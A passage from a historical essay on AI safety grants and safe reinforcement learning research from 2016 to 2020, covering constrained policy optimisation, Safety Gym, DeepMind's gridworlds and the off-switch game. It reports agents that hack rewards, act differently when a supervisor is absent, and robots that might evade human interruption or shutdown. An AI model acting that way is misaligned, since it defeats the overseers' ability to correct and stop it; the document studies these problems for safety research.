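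The small budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. Its earlier account of the competition partly explains the budgets. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this had led some strong applicants to withdraw and had left deep learning under-represented.

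The grants may have had more influence through government. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for putting language like the institute's into a foundation call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grant competition itself had played any part in this. It thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might also be connected, but had no evidence of a causal link.

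Its most important lesson was about relabelling existing research as safety work. The reviewers had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. They gave no examples, but the publication record makes their concern understandable. Ermon and colleagues had published a method of counting with random parity constraints in 2013, and Anqi Liu and Ziebart had published a worst-case classifier for shifted data in 2014. Both lines of research continued under the grants and appeared at the same kinds of machine-learning conference. This shows that research could gain the safety label without a change of problem, and $60,000 a year was never likely to persuade a laboratory to take up a new one. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, since a funder may reasonably pay for more research of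 a kind it already considers good.

The clearest change was in which researchers met each other. In April 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a workshop on self-reference and formal verification that included researchers from Cambridge, MIT and Stanford. That summer, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran a colloquium that drew over 50 people from 25 institutions. Dietterich spoke there on uncertainty and stayed for a two-day workshop on making AI systems transparent.

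## 2016 to 2020: safe exploration as a research problem at the AI laboratories

In June 2016, near the end of the first year of the Future of Life Institute's grants, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. They focus on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and set superintelligence aside. They argue that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Paul Christiano, one of the six, worked on the paper with support from his Future of Life Institute grant.

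### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
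- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its job in one kind of building and does something dangerous in another.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is needed when the right objective is impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is correct, because the system is still learning or has learned from the wrong data.

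The vase example recalls Bostrom's worry about a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal, but a researcher can put a vase in a simulator and measure how often it breaks. That made the subject respectable to people who disliked talk of superintelligence, though this approach also left things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which describes the original paper as a classification built on 170 earlier papers, matches three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that the original definitions miss.

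Safe exploration had the longest history of the five problems. Engineers usually dealt with it by programming in ways to avoid disaster. For example, a learning helicopter that gets too close to the ground might switch to a fixed routine that spins its propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all. They doubt it would work for a program running a power grid, which could fail in too many ways to list.

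"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts the earlier research into several approaches. An agent can be trained to avoid bad outcomes as well as to perform well on average, learn from human demonstrations, practise in a simulator, or ask a person before doing anything risky. Two further approaches are familiar from control theory. In "bounded exploration", the agent acts freely inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable, which is what a safe set provides. In "trusted policy oversight", a flying agent may dive towards the ground as long as a trusted controller could still pull out of the dive, which is how a safety filter works. The paper cites Moldovan and Abbeel's work on reversible actions, and links bounded exploration to H-infinity control, a branch of robust control.

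Control theory therefore entered the laboratories' safety agenda as a literature to borrow from. Amodei and colleagues were less enthusiastic about formal verification. They called the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance "impressive and successful", but listed the researchers who do such work as a neighbouring community and noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

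"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) noted that nobody had yet tried risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, and it called for a suite of test environments in which careless agents come to harm. Researchers at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind worked on both within four years.

### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, CPO, that trains neural networks to earn reward while keeping an expected cost below a set limit. The last author, Pieter Abbeel, had co-written the 2012 paper on Mars rovers and by then worked at both Berkeley and OpenAI.

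Training goes in rounds. In each round, the program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses the data to estimate how a change in the network's parameters would affect reward and cost, and then changes the parameters. These estimates can be wrong for the new policy because the data come from the old one. If a driving policy learns to take a corner faster, the old data may show the cost of doing so at that corner, but the car will now arrive at the next corner at a speed it has never tried.

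Achiam and colleagues accept this error and keep it small. They estimate the new policy's cost as

J_C(new) ≈ J_C(old) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

where J_C is the expected discounted cost. The states s come from the old policy and the actions a from the new one. A_C, the cost advantage, is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with what the old policy would usually do there. The estimate is good only if the two policies behave alike, so the algorithm restricts each update to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average difference from the old one is at most δ. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

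Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. For a small change Δ in the parameters, though, reward and cost change almost in a straight line, which gives a much easier problem:

maximise over Δ: g·Δ

subject to: c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g is the slope of the reward, b is the slope of the cost, and c is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H measures how much each change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour.

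For example, a policy might have only two parameters, with g = (4, 3), b = (10, 0), δ = 0.02 and H equal to the identity matrix, so that no step can be longer than 0.2. The current cost is 24 and the limit is 25. The best step for reward alone would be (0.16, 0.12), which raises the reward by 1.0 but also raises the cost by 1.6, to 25.6. The constraint allows the first parameter to rise by at most 0.1, so the algorithm takes the step (0.1, 0.17), which raises the reward by about 0.92 and the cost to 25. Because these changes are calculated from linear approximations, the algorithm then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

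Sometimes an earlier error has already pushed the cost well above the limit. If it is 28, no step of length 0.2 can bring it down by more than 2, so no allowed update satisfies the constraint. The algorithm then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region permits:

Δ = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b

In the example, this gives (−0.2, 0). The cost falls to 26 and the reward falls by 0.8. From there, an ordinary update can meet the constraint again.

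### What the bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove that a single update inside the trust region can't exceed the limit by more than a certain amount:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest average cost advantage, in magnitude, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The bound also covers the policies the agent uses while learning, which the plain constrained Markov decision process does not.

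The amount can be very large, however. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 198. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and each safe step as 0, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so a bound of 25 + 198 = 223 excludes no policy. The proof also assumes an exact solution of the trust-region problem, while the implementation uses linear approximations and samples. J_C is only an average, and an untrained policy may crash before the first update.

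Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit by penalising any change in behaviour. They didn't use it because the steps become too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. Instead they added a margin of safety. A second learned model predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and the program adds this prediction to the cost, so the agent is also penalised for coming close to danger.

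"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated bodies ranging from a sliding point to a simple humanoid with ten controls. In one task the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip, and in another it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO held the cost, the measure of constraint violations, close to its limit in every case. Fixed penalties did much worse. When a four-legged robot ran the circle task with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, it far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

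According to the paper's acknowledgements, the work's funding came from a National Science Foundation-backed centre for secure computing, the Berkeley DeepDrive research programme and Siemens, not from AI safety donors. The vocabulary had changed slightly, since the introduction cites *Concrete Problems* alongside the 2012 paper, but Altman had described the same problem in 1999. Abbeel and the control theorist Shankar Sastry supervised Achiam's dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

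### The Lagrangian method

A simpler way to enforce the same constraint is to subtract a fine from the reward, in proportion to the cost, and adjust the size of the fine during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

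The fine is called a Lagrange multiplier, written ν. The policy learns to maximise J_r − ν·J_C, where J_r is the expected reward, and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

ν(next) = max( 0, ν + α · (J_C − d) )

The number α sets how fast the fine changes. With d = 25, α = 0.02 and a starting fine of zero, training might go like this:

| Round | Average cost | Fine after the round |
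|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.38 |

The policy breaks the limit for three rounds, overshoots in the fourth and then settles. Only the final policy is guaranteed to meet the limit, and only if training converges. CPO instead recomputes the multiplier from scratch at every update.

A control engineer would recognise the multiplier as *integral control*, in which the controller adds up its past errors. A cruise control that works this way keeps adding throttle while the car is too slow, so it tends to overshoot. Adam Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel made this connection in 2020 and added terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change, as most industrial controllers do.

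Achiam and colleagues had compared the two methods in 2017 and found, as the theory suggests, that the Lagrangian method usually met the constraint in the end but broke it during training. On one task it worked well until about the 350th round, when the robot learned to run and the constrained quantity rose faster than the penalty could adjust.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released a much larger test in November 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that every research group had been using its own environments, which made methods hard to compare. They propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. They reject Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an agent should always be able to return, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as a factory robot gluing two parts together, as well as bad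 ones.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point slides and turns on a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks are moving to a goal, pressing the right button, and pushing a box to a target. The surroundings contain dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments, and nine more without hazards let researchers check that an agent can do the task.

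Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so an agent exactly at the limit throughout training would have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe contact. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the figure is 2.5 million. That is reasonable in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

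Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Two had no constraint: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which CPO extends, and a simpler relative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The other three were CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. The results below are scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Reward, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
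|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

CPO failed to meet the limit in almost every environment, and on Doggo it overshot by slightly more than PPO, which had no constraint. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. OpenAI deserves credit for describing the result as "overturning a previous result in the field", since Achiam was the lead author of the earlier result.

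The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues ran three random seeds per environment, tuned the settings by hand, and left out the learned safety margin that CPO had used in 2017. The missing margin probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in 2017 CPO had stayed near the limit without it, though on easier tasks. The finding has been slow to spread. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still cites the 2017 paper and gives as a main reason for using CPO that it generally outperforms primal-dual methods, the family that includes the Lagrangian one.

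The Lagrangian agents behaved more safely than PPO but earned only about a quarter to a third of its reward overall. The four-legged robot hardly did its tasks under constraints, although it learned to walk well without them. Ray and colleagues also see a fundamental limit on how far algorithms can reduce accidents during training if they have neither a model of their surroundings nor a memory of past data.

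### DeepMind's gridworlds

DeepMind's safety researchers had published a test suite two years before OpenAI did, but safe exploration was only one of the eight problems it covered. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents puzzles on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In most of them, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step.

Each puzzle has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a puzzle a *robustness* problem if the two functions are the same and a *specification* problem if they differ.

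For example, in the side-effects puzzle a box blocks the agent's path to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner, where it cannot be moved again, gets the agent to the goal in five steps and earns 45 points. Pushing it sideways takes seven steps and earns 43. The hidden function subtracts 10 for the cornered box, so the true scores are 35 and 43. An agent that sees only the reward therefore has an incentive to choose the worse route. In another puzzle, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut across a particular tile, but only when a supervisor is present.

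Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both put the box in the corner, and both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent had any information showing that these actions were wrong. In the safe-exploration puzzle, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water at every step. Both agents learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first, because neither algorithm could use the distance.

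To test distributional shift, Leike and colleagues moved a bridge over lava by one cell after training the agents. The agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points per episode, and some walked straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues recommend adapting methods from feedback and robust control to this problem.

In "AI Safety Gridworlds", Leike and colleagues also argue that specification should probably have higher priority than robustness in safety research. A more robust agent collects more reward, so a capable agent has an incentive to become robust on its own, but a faulty reward function gives it no reason to correct the fault. This argument is weaker for safe exploration than for the other robustness problems, because a robot that has to fall in water to learn that water is dangerous is already broken by the time it learns. Still, the argument implies that control theorists specialize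 in the less urgent half of the field.

The authors had close links to the older safety group. They developed the supervisor puzzle with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they thank Bostrom and Christiano for feedback. They write that they chose the problems with very powerful future systems in mind.

### A safety layer for data centres

Other DeepMind researchers were working on existing machines. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) start from equipment such as a data centre's cooling system, which must keep temperatures below a threshold at all times. They explain that CPO is unsuitable for this because it controls only an average.

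Their solution is a *safety layer*, a small calculation between the policy and the machine. It predicts the next value of a safety signal, such as temperature, with a formula that is linear in the action a:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a

A neural network learns g(s), the sensitivity of the signal to the action in state s, from logged data. If the predicted value is above the limit C, the layer makes the smallest possible correction:

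λ = max( 0, (g·a + current signal − C) / (g·g) )

corrected action = a − λg

Suppose the temperature is 26 °C, the limit is 27 °C, and each unit of the action (turning the cooling down) adds 2 °C by the next step. The policy outputs 0.8, which would raise the temperature to 27.6 °C. Then λ = 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the corrected action is 0.5, which raises it to exactly 27 °C.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay away from walls. Over ten runs of each task, the agent with the layer never broke a constraint during reinforcement learning. It also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only agent to learn, because the others kept hitting walls and starting over.

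The count of zero violations excludes the episodes used to learn g(s). The researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and any of these could end in a violation. They argue that a real plant already has such logs, along with a backup controller that takes over near the limits.

The more serious restriction is that the layer predicts only one step ahead. At 20 m/s, full braking at 8 m/s² shortens the distance a car covers in the next tenth of a second by only 4 cm. A layer that monitors the gap to a wall would therefore intervene far too late. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by starting the correction at a manually chosen distance before the real boundary. A safe set computed by reachability analysis would supply that distance, but computing the set requires a model of the motion.

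This is a safety filter with learned parts, and a control engineer could easily read the paper. It cites neither *Concrete Problems* nor Bostrom. Within a few months, one company had published work on "safe exploration" for two largely separate audiences.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 the DeepMind safety team started a blog. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the gridworlds paper, announced it on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The opening post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, adds a third category to the two in the gridworlds paper. Specification is about defining what the system should do, robustness is about making it keep doing so under disturbances, and the new category, *assurance*, is about monitoring and controlling it once it is running.

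In the example of the car and the wall, specification means deciding whether "never touch the wall" is really what the owner wants. Robustness means planning for weak brakes. Assurance means checking the sensor, reading the log and being able to stop the car. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used DeepMind's three headings to explain AI safety to policymakers.

Robust control and safe exploration fit under robustness, and safety filters fit partly under assurance. Control theorists had the least to offer on specification, which they normally take as given.

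### Does a cost function assume the problem away?

This was also the main objection to constrained reinforcement learning. Somebody has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it may be as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues described the objection as the view that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues used a vase to represent everything a designer forgets to mention, and asked what to do when there are too many such things to list. Safety Gym lists vases explicitly. In its harder goal-seeking environments, hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1. In the easier ones, a vase is present but carries no cost, so the agent has no incentive to avoid it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent avoids listed hazards and leaves the task of completing the list to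 others.

Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn a cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward function, so constraints don't compete with that research. They add that separating what to do from what to avoid may make learning easier, because a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They also argue that a designer who sets a limit chooses an outcome directly and doesn't have to guess which penalty will produce it.

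The last reply is the best supported, since the 2017 experiments showed how badly a guessed penalty can go wrong. Ray and colleagues present the easier learning and transfer of constraints as conjectures, and they leave combining constraints with human judgements to future work. None of the replies helps with a hazard that neither the designer nor the human judges thought of. Separate constraints make a specification easier to write and reuse, but they can't show that it is complete. Researchers later tried combining constraints with human judgements in language models, using a method called Safe RLHF.

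### Safe exploration after the laboratories moved on

OpenAI turned to language models, and its Safety Gym code is now marked as an archive, according to the *safety-gym* entry in SourcePulse, a directory of open-source software. University groups took over the upkeep. Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University released the main successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023, and their group maintains it. Safety-Gymnasium keeps the robots-and-hazards format and adds multi-agent tasks and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. Some of the same researchers developed Safe RLHF.

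The strongest results on Safety-Gymnasium support Ray and colleagues' guess that agents with a memory or a learned model of their surroundings would do better. SafeDreamer, a 2024 system also from Peking University, plans inside a learned model and uses a Lagrangian multiplier. Its paper reports almost no safety violations on a range of the benchmark's tasks. That is a large improvement on the 2019 baselines, but the robots were simulated, and a low violation count at the end of training doesn't mean that training was free of accidents.

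*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, presents safe-control-gym, a benchmark suite from researchers there with algorithms ranging from control theory to reinforcement learning. It can be used to test a robust controller and a neural network on the same task. Safety Gym's five algorithms were all learning algorithms, so it offered no such comparison.

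Later methods also built on CPO. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) removes the need for a separate recovery step by improving the reward first and then moving the policy back to satisfy the constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's trust region and cost estimates. It is named after Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to limit how often it can exceed its average by a given amount. For example, if episodes have an average cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 5, at most one in five can have a cost of 25 or more. The inequality offers a way to move from limits on averages towards limits on probabilities, which control engineers had wanted from the start.

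*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds with Safety Gym among the field's benchmarks. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the gridworlds to test whether an agent can work out unstated safety rules from experience, and adds written versions of the same dilemmas set in office work, such as moving a database or reviewing compliance. Bista's 2026 textbook covers safe reinforcement learning in the same part as multi-agent and hierarchical learning, and the running examples are drones and communication networks. Learning from human feedback, the technique used to align language models, is in a separate part.

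## 2016 to 2020: philanthropic grants to university robotics and learning-based control

In 2016 Open Philanthropy began choosing which professors to fund, instead of adding money to another charity's competition. That year it gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell. It then made four smaller grants to named researchers by 2019.

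| Recipient | Year | Amount | Years | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | How machines can learn human values, and what those values are like |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 | Attacks on learning systems, verified implementations, uncertainty, instructions in ordinary language |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 | Robots with badly specified objectives |
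| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | 2018 | $1,145,000 | 3 | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 | Robustness, learning values, combining people's preferences |

The grants total about $10.6 million, slightly more than Elon Musk's whole gift to the Future of Life Institute. Each of the four smaller grants paid between $330,000 and $385,000 a year, which was enough to pay several graduate students and around six times the average for a project in the 2015 competition.

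### Paying to establish a field

Open Philanthropy said it wanted these grants to build a field as well as produce research. It expected the Berkeley centre to help in "establishing AI safety research as a field", and observed that successful philanthropists had very often built new fields by founding academic centres. Its three stated goals for the grant to Liang were a pipeline of younger researchers, progress on technical problems, and a firmer standing for AI safety as a field. For a funder with these goals, bringing research under the name "AI safety" is part of the purpose of a grant, because students can't easily choose a field that has no name or professors.

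The case that the money made a difference is strongest for the centre. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but had committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. It still gave only a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

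Satinder Singh Baveja, whose 1994 method helped a robot learn its way around obstacles, was a founding member of the centre. But the centre's proposed topics were about human values, including how to define partly observable terms such as "health" and how to handle people's inconsistency. None of the five grants listed safe sets or stability proofs as a topic. Abbeel and Tamar co-wrote the 2017 paper on constrained policy optimisation, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, describes their award in *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* as support for "interpretable decision making with generative models". Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, planned to have students work on robustness and value learning.

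Open Philanthropy had become worried about researchers who relabelled existing work, and it treated Liang quite differently from how the Future of Life Institute had treated its applicants. It first paid him $25,000 for time to discuss the larger grant. Two technical advisers read his proposal, and Open Philanthropy planned to check on the work about every six months. The advisers disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of the plan. Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and keep arguing about it. This was a sensible way to treat a good researcher, but it also meant that the grant itself didn't require him to change the problem he worked on.

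### Robots that might dodge their supervisors

Levine taught robots to act from camera images, and Dragan studied how robots and people work together. Open Philanthropy expected each to spend about a fifth of their time on the project, with four graduate students. Their proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* (Levine and Dragan, 2017), starts from the claim that the number of ways to misread a simple reward grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. If so, small test worlds like DeepMind's gridworlds would miss much of the problem, and researchers would need real robots to study it. Levine and Dragan call this argument plausible but do not measure the growth rate.

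They asked four questions:

- How far can present algorithms abuse or misread simple instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
- What problems appear that the AI safety literature has not identified?
- How well do existing remedies work, such as estimating uncertainty or inferring the reward from human behaviour?
- How visible are the problems, and can people spot them from simple cues?

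In some experiments, the researchers would deliberately set a task that invites a wrong solution. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering a container of liquid might learn to empty it first, because an empty container is easier to carry. In others, robots would run for long periods around people while the researchers watched what went wrong. The researchers also wanted to study the biases a robot acquires by choosing its own practice. In an earlier grasping experiment, Levine's robot learned early on to pick up rubber erasers and then overwhelmingly preferred them to everything else.

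Levine and Dragan's most unusual plan was to study human oversight by having a person repeatedly stop the robot by hand, or guide it through the task, while it kept maximising a fixed reward. They wanted to know whether the robot would develop ways to avoid these interventions, how long this would take, and whether the same methods would work on other people. They also planned to record how untrained users try to correct a robot, including their gestures and words.

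Levine and Dragan wrote that these questions "bridge the gap between robotics and AI safety", and the oversight experiment supports that claim. It was meant to test whether a robot arm would show an early form of the resistance to being switched off that worried Bostrom. Few robotics laboratories would design a task for that purpose on their own. André Platzer's team had used its 2015 grant to improve a prover it already had, whereas this proposal would have changed the research problem as well as the funder. A negative result would have been hard to interpret, since a robot with no model of people may be incapable of evading them. Levine and Dragan anticipated this objection, writing that the experimental methods would remain useful even if the particular findings did not.

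Open Philanthropy's page on the grant links to the proposal but lists no results, so it doesn't show which experiments the two laboratories completed. According to the page, they could change their focus during the four years. The eraser result came before the grant, and a paper by Andrea Bajcsy, Dragan and others on robots that learn from a person's push was already under review when the two professors applied.

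### From inverse optimal control to a game

The proposal's remedies came partly from control theory. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost function and looks for the controller that minimises it. Inverse optimal control works backwards from a controller to a cost function that it minimises, a problem that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed for linear systems in 1964.

Suppose a driver braking from 20 m/s to a stop dislikes both delay and hard braking. Braking at a constant rate a takes 20/a seconds. If the driver minimises 20/a + w·a², where w is the weight on comfort, the best choice of a satisfies w = 10/a³. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² has w = 1.25, and one who brakes at 5 m/s² has w = 0.08. An observer can infer w from the braking rate, provided that the driver is minimising an objective of this form.

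Russell and Andrew Ng brought the question into machine learning around 2000 as *inverse reinforcement learning*, and Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 to train programs from demonstrations. Levine called it "inverse reinforcement learning" in his 2010 and 2011 papers and "inverse optimal control" in papers from 2012 and 2016.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning directly. A robot that copies a person's reward might learn to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where the spare beans are, even though this takes longer.

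They therefore define a game with two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over the values θ could take. The robot updates its estimate of θ while its objective stays fixed. In the best pair of strategies, the person may teach and the robot may learn, although neither behavior is written into the definition.

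Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. An "expert" who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average value of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, makes one of each.

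Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a larger test on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. Demonstrations designed to teach the robot outperformed expert demonstrations on all three measures, though a program gave the demonstrations rather than a person. The robot learned best when it expected somewhat imperfect behaviour, because many different rewards can lead to the same perfect path.

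The game is hard to solve exactly, even though the robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. The solution also assumes that both players follow an agreed strategy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational.

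The 2016 paper acknowledges support from DARPA, the Berkeley DeepDrive programme, the Future of Life Institute and the new Berkeley centre. Safety funding therefore helped Russell's group move to a substantively different problem, from inferring the cost function that explains a person's behaviour, as in inverse optimal control, to working out how a machine should act while it is still unsure of that function.

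### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to Bostrom's worry about machines that resist being switched off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and it doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or press the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is

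Δ = E[ p(U)·U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

where p(U) is the probability that the person lets it proceed. A positive Δ means that waiting is better than both alternatives.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, they stop every bad action, so waiting is worth 6 on average and Δ = 4. If the robot instead assigns a 100 per cent chance to the action being worth +10, waiting adds nothing and Δ = 0.

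People make mistakes, which changes the result. The table gives Δ for the same stakes with a person who never errs and with one who presses the wrong way 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Δ, no errors | Δ, 10 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 95 per cent | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 per cent | 0.0 | −1.0 |

If a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot waits for the person only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less often when more is at stake, but the robot still has to weigh the same two quantities against each other. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

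Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot permanently uncertain reduces its performance, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. But as evidence accumulates, its uncertainty falls, and so does its incentive to wait. This does no harm if the robot has learned the right values. If its starting beliefs ruled out the truth, it may become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring. The starting beliefs act like a disturbance bound in robust control, and in both cases the guarantee fails when the truth lies outside what was assumed.

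The paper leaves wrong models to future work and assumes that the robot learns about U only from the person's choice at the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the paper's central condition, proving that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

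This paper thanks Open Philanthropy by name, along with the Berkeley centre and the Future of Life Institute.

### Learning without leaving the safe region

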